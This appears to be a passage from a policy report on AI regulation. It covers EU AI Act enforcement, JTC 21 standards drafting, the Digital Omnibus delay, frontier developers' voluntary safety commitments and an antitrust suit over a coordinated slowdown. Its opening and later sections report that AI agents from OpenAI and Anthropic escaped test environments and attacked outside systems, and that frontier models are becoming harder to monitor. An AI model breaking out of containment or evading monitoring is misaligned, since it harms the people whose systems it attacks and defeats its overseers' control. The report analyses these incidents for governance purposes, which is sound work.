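The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers conclude that a break-in from a test environment is outside the Commission's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who interprets the Act differently. The official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment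 and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The lawyers' reading fits the Act's wording more naturally, since escaping doesn't put a model on the market, but the Commission's fits the Act's purpose better. A research exemption makes sense as long as the research stays inside the laboratory, and people whose systems an agent attacks are no better off because the developer was only testing it. A court may eventually have to decide.

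On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

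In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a fine against any developer of general-purpose models.

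Signing has not protected OpenAI and Anthropic from scrutiny. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but the only publicly known follow-up questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic. This is only weak evidence that the Commission treats non-signatories more gently, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out the best-known attacks. But there is also no public sign of the closer supervision that Commission guidance said Meta might face.

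Limited staff may be part of the reason. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more. Checking a company's own compliance system probably takes longer than checking whether it followed the code, so a refusal to sign creates extra work for the regulator as well as the company.

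### Dissent, or a weaker law

The simplest defence of Meta is that EU legislators made the code voluntary. If every large developer had to sign in practice, 13 experts would have written binding law that no parliament had voted on. Meta remained subject to the Act after refusing to sign. It also refused in public and gave at least general reasons, which is more open than many of the ways companies try to weaken a rule, such as privately asking for a clause to be deleted.

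A remark by Virkkunen in Lisbon partly supports Meta's complaint about overreach. She described having outside experts test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act requires evaluations, but only the code expressly requires outside evaluators. If the Commission treats the code's measures as the legal minimum, a company that refused to sign could still be held to most of them.

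There is also a good case against Meta. The Act relies on terms such as "state of the art", which mean little until regulators and companies agree on what counts. Soder and Prović describe the code as a guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the Act, and it becomes a more convincing guide as more companies follow it. A large developer that does not sign can present less demanding practices as equally adequate. If the AI Office accepted them, signatories would be applying stricter safeguards than the law required and could withdraw from the code.

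So far Meta's refusal has not had that effect. No other large American developer has rejected the whole code, and even xAI accepted the chapter on safety. Whether Meta is trying to weaken the law depends mostly on what it does in place of the code's measures. If it uses independent evaluators and reports incidents as quickly as the code requires, it objects mainly to making the promise. If it does much less, it is contesting the duty itself. Publishing a gap analysis of Meta's measures against the code's would let outsiders judge which it is doing.

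Signatories can also influence how the law is interpreted, through a taskforce chaired by the AI Office that discusses how to apply the code consistently. A company that wants a lenient reading may achieve more there than by refusing to sign. The research exemption could matter even more, because if OpenAI or Anthropic relied on it in formal proceedings and won, the Commission would have no authority over much of what happens inside a laboratory before release, both for companies that signed the code and for Meta.

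## Technical standards: how drafting and delay change a legal duty

The EU's code of practice spells out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Harmonised standards are supposed to do the same for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. For example, the Act requires the risks remaining in such a system to be "acceptable" but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. These duties fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. A provider may be a large developer or a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model.

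By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The current drafts therefore affect frontier developers mainly where they sell high-risk systems themselves. But committees often reuse definitions, so a draft about hiring software could influence later standards for models.

### From request to presumption of conformity

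CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21. A company has no vote there, so it joins a national body, usually for a fee, and asks for a seat on the "mirror committee" that decides the country's position.

| Stage | What happens | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
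| Request | The Commission asks for standards on listed subjects and sets a deadline | Lobby the Commission over the scope |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the text | Get employees appointed through national bodies; supply draft text |
| Public enquiry | National bodies collect comments and vote on the draft | Comment, and argue for a position in each mirror committee it belongs to |
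| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the revised text | Argue for a position in the same committees |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard and publishes its reference in the Official Journal | Make its case to the Commission, or ask a government to object |

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete all five stages. The Commission requested it in May 2023. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 and was open to 17 partner and liaison organisations as well as the national bodies, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 (iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026)), and the Official Journal cited the standard that October, nearly three and a half years after the request.

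Citation gives a standard its legal effect. A provider that applies a cited standard is presumed to meet the matching duty (the *presumption of conformity*), but authorities can still find that it applied the standard badly. The presumption is also narrow, since EN 18286 counts only towards Article 17 of the Act, on quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). For certain biometric systems, a provider may assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

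Some companies had hoped that products would fall outside the high-risk category if they followed harmonised standards and their makers had checked them internally. The Commission rejected that reading in its draft guidelines of May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard, but it says it may not interfere in the technical content as long as the text fits the law. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 in February 2026, when the Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. These officials advise on the law and comment on drafts but don't write them. After a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep,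 restrict or withdraw the citation.

### How wording decides strictness

*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21, went to national bodies for enquiry in May 2026. Much depends on the wording of such a standard. Suppose a provider's hiring software wrongly rejects 6% of qualified applicants over 50 and 3% of younger ones. Fixing the difference would cost €2 million, and the provider expects to pay €500,000 in claims if it does nothing.

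A standard might require the company to manage risks in line with its own objectives. The company could then compare the two sums and leave the software unchanged. A second version might require it to set a limit in advance, based on the effect on applicants, and to publish its reasons. The company would then pass with a limit of five percentage points but fail with a limit of two. A third version might set the limit at one percentage point for everyone, and the software would fail.

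The sample size also affects whether a test can detect a gap. If the provider tested 200 qualified applicants from each age group, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, so the test couldn't reliably distinguish a three-point gap from no gap. With 10,000 in each group, the margin would fall to about 0.6 points. A standard with a strict limit and no minimum sample could therefore be easier to satisfy than one with a looser limit and an adequate minimum sample. A fixed limit also may not suit every tool, because a gap that is tolerable in early screening may be intolerable in a tool that makes the final decision.

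JTC 21 has already argued over the first of these approaches. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. International standards define it more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation. The difference became important because CEN and CENELEC have agreements to give international standards appropriate priority if they meet European requirements. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation of JTC 21, 35% of CEN's standards in 2023 were direct adoptions of texts from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and 81% of CENELEC's came from ISO's electrical counterpart, the IEC.

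According to one expert, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for the European project. Using the standard would have been cheaper for companies that already followed it, and a single international standard saves duplicate work. But the standard deals with internal management, and a company with excellent internal procedures can still sell a harmful product. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because of its concept of risk, and JTC 21 went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law.

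The companies lost the main point, but the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. They may have had more success with less visible clauses. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts, and corporate employees had edited six of the seven texts for which the committee listed an editor. Civil society groups with seats in JTC 21 don't automatically get seats at ISO, so they often first see a text after its structure is settled.

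The Commission's checklist for finished standards limits vagueness: it calls for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. This would probably rule out the first version of the hypothetical standard, but it might not rule out the second, in which the company chooses its own limit and an assessor can verify that the company kept to it.

### Who sits on JTC 21

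JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they took part, added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and checked other online profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one. The report names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

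The method has limits. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, and the researchers couldn't confirm every claim of membership. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership, so a LinkedIn search may well overrepresent them, although the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online.

In January 2025 the Commission acknowledged that most of the experts still came from industry and called this a functional feature of technical standards. In February 2026 it instead cited a questionnaire, launched by JTC 21's inclusiveness group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform. Both counts could be right if the questionnaire treated consultants as independents, because without consultants the corporate share of Corporate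 Europe Observatory's sample is only 38%. It therefore matters who the consultants' clients are, but consultants do not have to disclose this.

Better evidence comes from the few national bodies that publish who sits on their mirror committees, since these committees decide how countries vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats in France and Britain and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society had 4% of seats in France and two of 89 in Britain. A multinational can also join the committee in every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described an expert defending another country's comment that had come from the expert's own company.

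CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman that anyone can comment during the enquiry and that they had made unusual efforts to inform the public about JTC 21. The Commission added that writing standards takes people who know how the technology works and that companies are the main users of standards. It also declined to apply the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because they would exclude AI providers altogether. This is a good argument against banning industry experts, but it doesn't justify keeping their employers from the public.

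Standards committees also work by consensus, so they try to resolve sustained objections instead of counting votes. A small organisation with a persistent expert can therefore have more influence than its size suggests. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group. But consensus also favours whoever can attend every meeting. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work across all fields.

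The committee's secrecy is harder to defend. Participants may not reveal who said what, or who they work for, without permission, and working documents stay within the committee. The Commission argues that a draft is not law until the Official Journal cites it, so the public's right to read the law does not cover drafts and minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's highest court had not settled whether the public interest also requires access to those documents. In November she asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies became more open, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

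### Late standards and a later law

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August. European standards take about six years on average, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), but the Commission had allowed less than two, starting before legislators had finished the Act. When Commission staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that big technology companies were stalling to keep the work at ISO. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 gives this some support, but the short schedule and the problems with the drafts are simpler explanations.

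On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mistral, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. They wanted to delay the duties for general-purpose models, due a month later, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, to allow time to simplify the rules. Most of the companies used AI or made products containing it, with Mistral the main exception. The Commission refused the next day.

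In October, to speed up the work, the standards bodies' technical board let JTC 21 publish a draft without a formal vote if the enquiry was positive, and asked for small groups of already active experts to finish the late texts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported. The warning was reasonable. If JTC 21 skipped the vote, it would address comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). An outsider's objection could then come too late to change the text that gained legal force, while a developer with an expert in the drafting group would already have had a chance to shape it. EN 18286, the first cited standard, did go to a formal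 vote.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone the high-risk duties after all. Virkkunen said standards and guidelines had to be ready first and denied that the EU was backing down (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The Omnibus became law on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started.

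| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After it | Do late standards explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 | Largely |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 | Partly; the old date was still a year away |
| Machinery | Full high-risk regime of the AI Act | Mainly under the machinery regulation | No; the stated reason is overlap between laws |
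| General-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025 | No postponement | Not applicable |

The companies therefore got a shorter delay than they had requested for high-risk systems, and none for general-purpose models. The change for machinery is better evidence of industrial influence than the new dates, because the lack of finished standards does not explain it. Siemens was among the change's main supporters, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. The Commission must still write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and these requirements should apply by August 2028, so the change is not a simple exemption (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

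Even the first postponement was a choice, because the Act never made its duties conditional on standards and a provider can prove compliance in other ways. The Commission could also have written substitute "common specifications", though it said in February 2026 that it was not planning to. But a small company would have struggled to interpret the Act alone, and many member states had not yet set up the authorities meant to supervise it. Some delay was therefore sensible, but setting it at 16 months was a political judgement.

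The delay also exempts some products for longer than 16 months. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stricter terms apply to systems for public authorities. A company that started selling hiring software to private employers in early 2027 could keep selling the same model after December without meeting the new duties.

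The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with the dates in the table as the latest possible start. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Under the Commission's proposal, the people who write a standard could also have influenced when the duties began, and the companies that employ many of them benefit from delay. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but they don't guarantee that the standards will be ready. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the standard on logging, which covers the records a system keeps of its own operation. If the Commission then took ten weeks to cite it, as it did after the listed publication date of EN 18286, providers would have less than four months to use it before the duties began.

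The Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. It would cut the average drafting time to about four years, make the process more transparent and allow more use of alternative specifications. Stronger powers to use alternatives would reduce any advantage a company could gain from a stalled committee.

### Voluntary standards in the United States

NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 to describe how organisations can identify, measure and manage risks from AI. NIST staff wrote it after workshops and public comments on drafts, so companies could argue publicly for changes but had no vote. No federal law requires private companies to follow the framework, and none gives them a general presumption of compliance if they do.

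State legislatures have given voluntary AI frameworks and standards some legal force. Texas's AI law of 2025 offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through testing or internal review and substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, referred to NIST's framework and to ISO/IEC 42001, which the European Commission later found unsuitable for Europe. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. A change to a voluntary text can therefore alter what a company must do or explain under state law without a new vote in the legislature.

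Courts can also use voluntary standards as evidence of what a careful company would have done, but a company can follow industry practice and still be negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most of the industry did not yet carry them. A developer that helps write a lenient standard could still lose a negligence case if a court thinks the whole industry was careless.

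NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the industry's main federal contact for testing AI models. CAISI runs voluntary evaluations for national security risks and helps NIST write guidelines, but it cannot license models or fine companies. OpenAI has asked California to develop its evaluation standards with NIST. Doing so would give CAISI's work more influence over state law, but the state would still have to make the standards binding.

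CAISI is also responsible for representing American interests abroad and resisting foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. One way it can do this is through international standards. If American companies and officials persuade ISO to adopt a text, JTC 21 has to consider it as a starting point, and European experts who want stricter requirements must show where the text falls short of the AI Act.

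## Voluntary commitments: rules that developers write and can revise

Developers have much more control over their own voluntary commitments than over technical standards, and they can use these commitments to contest safety rules. A company can offer a pledge to make a law seem unnecessary, or write one early in the hope that legislators will copy it. If the company later finds the pledge too strict, it can revise it without a vote or a court's permission.

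### The 2023 and 2024 commitments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have models tested internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, and share information about risks. The commitments were to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that turned part of the testing pledge into a reporting duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left only the voluntary pledge.

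At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below that level.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the earlier commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company's security was poor, because companies have good reasons to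 keep security measures secret.

The Seoul commitments led more companies to publish safety frameworks. METR, the evaluation nonprofit, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded those 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria go beyond what the companies had promised in Seoul, so a low score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. But the study found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, and the Seoul text had asked for something close to that.

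Vague wording also makes it hard to establish a breach. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a document on its safety testing about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the first release experimental and said it was honouring its promises, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

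### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, that version required the company to "temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It specified capabilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and the safeguards each required. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

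Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are among the industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether Anthropic must delay a model now depends largely on its competitors.

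| Situation | What Anthropic promises in version 3.0 | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
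| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks strong safeguards | To explain its decision in a published risk report | No |

A pause would hurt Anthropic most in the fourth situation, which is probably also the most likely of the four. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. This is a real check on the chief executive, but the board and the trust are both part of Anthropic's own governance.

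Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. The reasoning is sound within limits, since a pause by one company might protect nobody if another released an equally dangerous model a month later.

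But Anthropic conceded in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It could also have kept the pledge and added an exception for a reckless competitor. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It previously had to justify continuing without the safeguards it had specified, but under the new policy it can continue by default and has to delay only in certain circumstances.

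Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded safety promises from any lab were now worthless. Saying that Anthropic broke its commitments is too simple, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and it announced the change openly. The claim that the change damaged trust is easier to defend. A promise to stop is useful to outsiders mainly because it should hold when the developer has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew its promise while citing competition.

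The new version did add duties. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and it released reports in February and August 2026. Anthropic must state in them when it thinks its models pose significant risks, even if other developers' models add more risk. It needs outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

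### Small revisions

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since 2023, and some of the less noticed changes affected how demanding it was. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying on its policy updates page that the short interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security standard had to resist. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. This is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic announced that it was applying it for the first time.

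Other revisions strengthened the policy. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. That month Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause in cases the policy didn't cover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the latest in mid-November, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work in 2026 after their agents' break-ins, so a company can stop without having promised to. But the original pledge was meant to prevent harm, and these pauses came only after the break-ins.

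Two of the promises to delay in version 3.4 apply only to "highly capable" models, so when they apply depends on how Anthropic defines that term. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally multiply effective computing power by nine in a year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase.

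Under this second test, AI could be doing a very large share of the research without triggering the commitments, as long as other obstacles kept overall progress steady. Anthropic's reason is that steady progress gives no strong sign of runaway acceleration. That is reasonable if acceleration is the main worry, but less reassuring to someone who worries about models doing research that nobody checks.

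### OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, also deals with the problem of a reckless competitor. In the version it published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set conditions. Before an adjustment, it would have to:

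- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge that it was making the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Under the framework, "more protective" means more protective than the other developer's safeguards, and OpenAI must share information to support this claim.

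Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Those responding included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The clause could lead to a race to the bottom. If a competitor released a model that had hardly any filters and gave detailed help with biological weapons, OpenAI could loosen its own filters considerably and still be the more careful of the two. A third company with a similar clause could then do the same.

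The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but its effect depends on how OpenAI measures risk. A second source of dangerous help can add more risk than it seems to when anyone can already get that help from the competitor. The competitor might repair or withdraw its model a week later, leaving OpenAI's weakened version as the easiest to misuse. A second source also helps people whom the first one has banned. OpenAI would make these judgements itself, since the published conditions do not require an outside evaluator to confirm them.

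One point in favour of the clause is that OpenAI must announce any adjustment, so it cannot quietly match a competitor without breaking its own policy. The clause is also narrower in one respect than Anthropic's current policy. OpenAI may lower a requirement only after an actual release by a less careful competitor, while Anthropic has made no general promise to stop.

Any such comparison also depends on how firm the remaining requirements are. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it says too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A company that can decide fairly freely that its safeguards are sufficient may rarely need an exception.

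OpenAI has since published a separate document on its legal duties and has said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It has also said it will keep developing the framework, so it can change or drop the 2025 conditions.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

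Each company agreed to four layers of oversight. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models did not hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would check them again. An independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

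The accord is more specific about who supervises whom than about what the supervisors must find. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls work "as intended" even if the company designed them to do very little. The companies also appear free to choose their own auditors, which leaves the conflict of interest that Anthropic wanted California to solve with a common fund. Accounts of the text mention no duty to publish the auditors' findings.

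*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later put into law. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point. If lawmakers use it as one, the companies will have supplied the law's structure, as they did with SB 53's safety frameworks.

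Federal agencies published incident practices in October as guidance for developers generally, and signing the accord does not oblige a company to follow them. Amodei and Brockman both asked for more in their proposals of 30 November, two months after signing, which suggests that not every signatory saw the accord as a substitute for law. A company that did want a substitute can still cite the accord when a legislator proposes compulsory audits.

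### When a broken pledge breaks the law

A voluntary pledge can still be the basis of a consumer protection case. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect what they buy or do. Most states have similar laws, and eight attorneys general are suing OpenAI over its claims about ChatGPT's safety.

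Suppose a company tells hospitals that outside evaluators test every model before release. A hospital chooses the company for that reason, and the company then releases a model without that testing while leaving the claim on its website. The case for deception would be strong, but much weaker if the company had said that it "aims" to use outside evaluators, or had announced beforehand that it was ending the practice. Breaking a promise is usually not deceptive in itself, so a regulator would look for evidence that the company never meant to keep it, or that it let people go on believing a claim that was no longer true.

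Companies can therefore reduce their legal exposure through cautious wording. Anthropic's new policy requires a safety roadmap, and the company describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which it will grade itself. This wording is honest, and a company might set more ambitious goals if it doesn't fear a lawsuit over each one. It also means that missing a goal would rarely amount to deception.

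It is hard to challenge a company for openly revising its policy, but the company can't always apply the new policy to people who relied on the old one. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, for changing its privacy policy and then sharing data it had collected under the old policy. Fewer people have obviously relied on a safety pledge in this way, since someone harmed by a dangerous model may never have been the developer's customer or read its policy.

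A statute can make a developer's commitments enforceable without proof that anyone was misled. California's SB 53 does this for large frontier developers, which must follow their own frameworks while those are in force. A developer can still revise its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

Which document counts as the framework affects which promises the state can enforce. OpenAI says it wrote its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal requirements, including SB 53 and the EU code. Its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. Separate documents are reasonable because statutes use their own terms and thresholds, but a company could put modest promises in the document that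 the state enforces and ambitious ones in the document that it advertises. SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to the advertised document, but simply failing to follow that document might not be a violation.

Even an enforceable framework can be ambiguous. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. A developer may benefit from ambiguity in rules it wrote, unless regulators and courts interpret that ambiguity against it.

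### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

If pausing alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, it could agree with its competitors that they will all pause. In the United States, such an agreement may be illegal. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had good effects.

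On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate on slowing development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, in federal court in northern California (TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026)). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and claim that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable.

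The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a complaint quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Their argument has precedent in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify a restraint of trade by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

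Proving an agreement will be harder. Companies can lawfully reach the same decision separately, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to give plausible grounds for thinking that competitors had agreed. Four executives endorsing an idea in public is weak evidence of a deal, especially without a schedule or a limit on what each company may build. Altman's one concrete promise that day was to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators access like employees have, which does not in itself restrict output.

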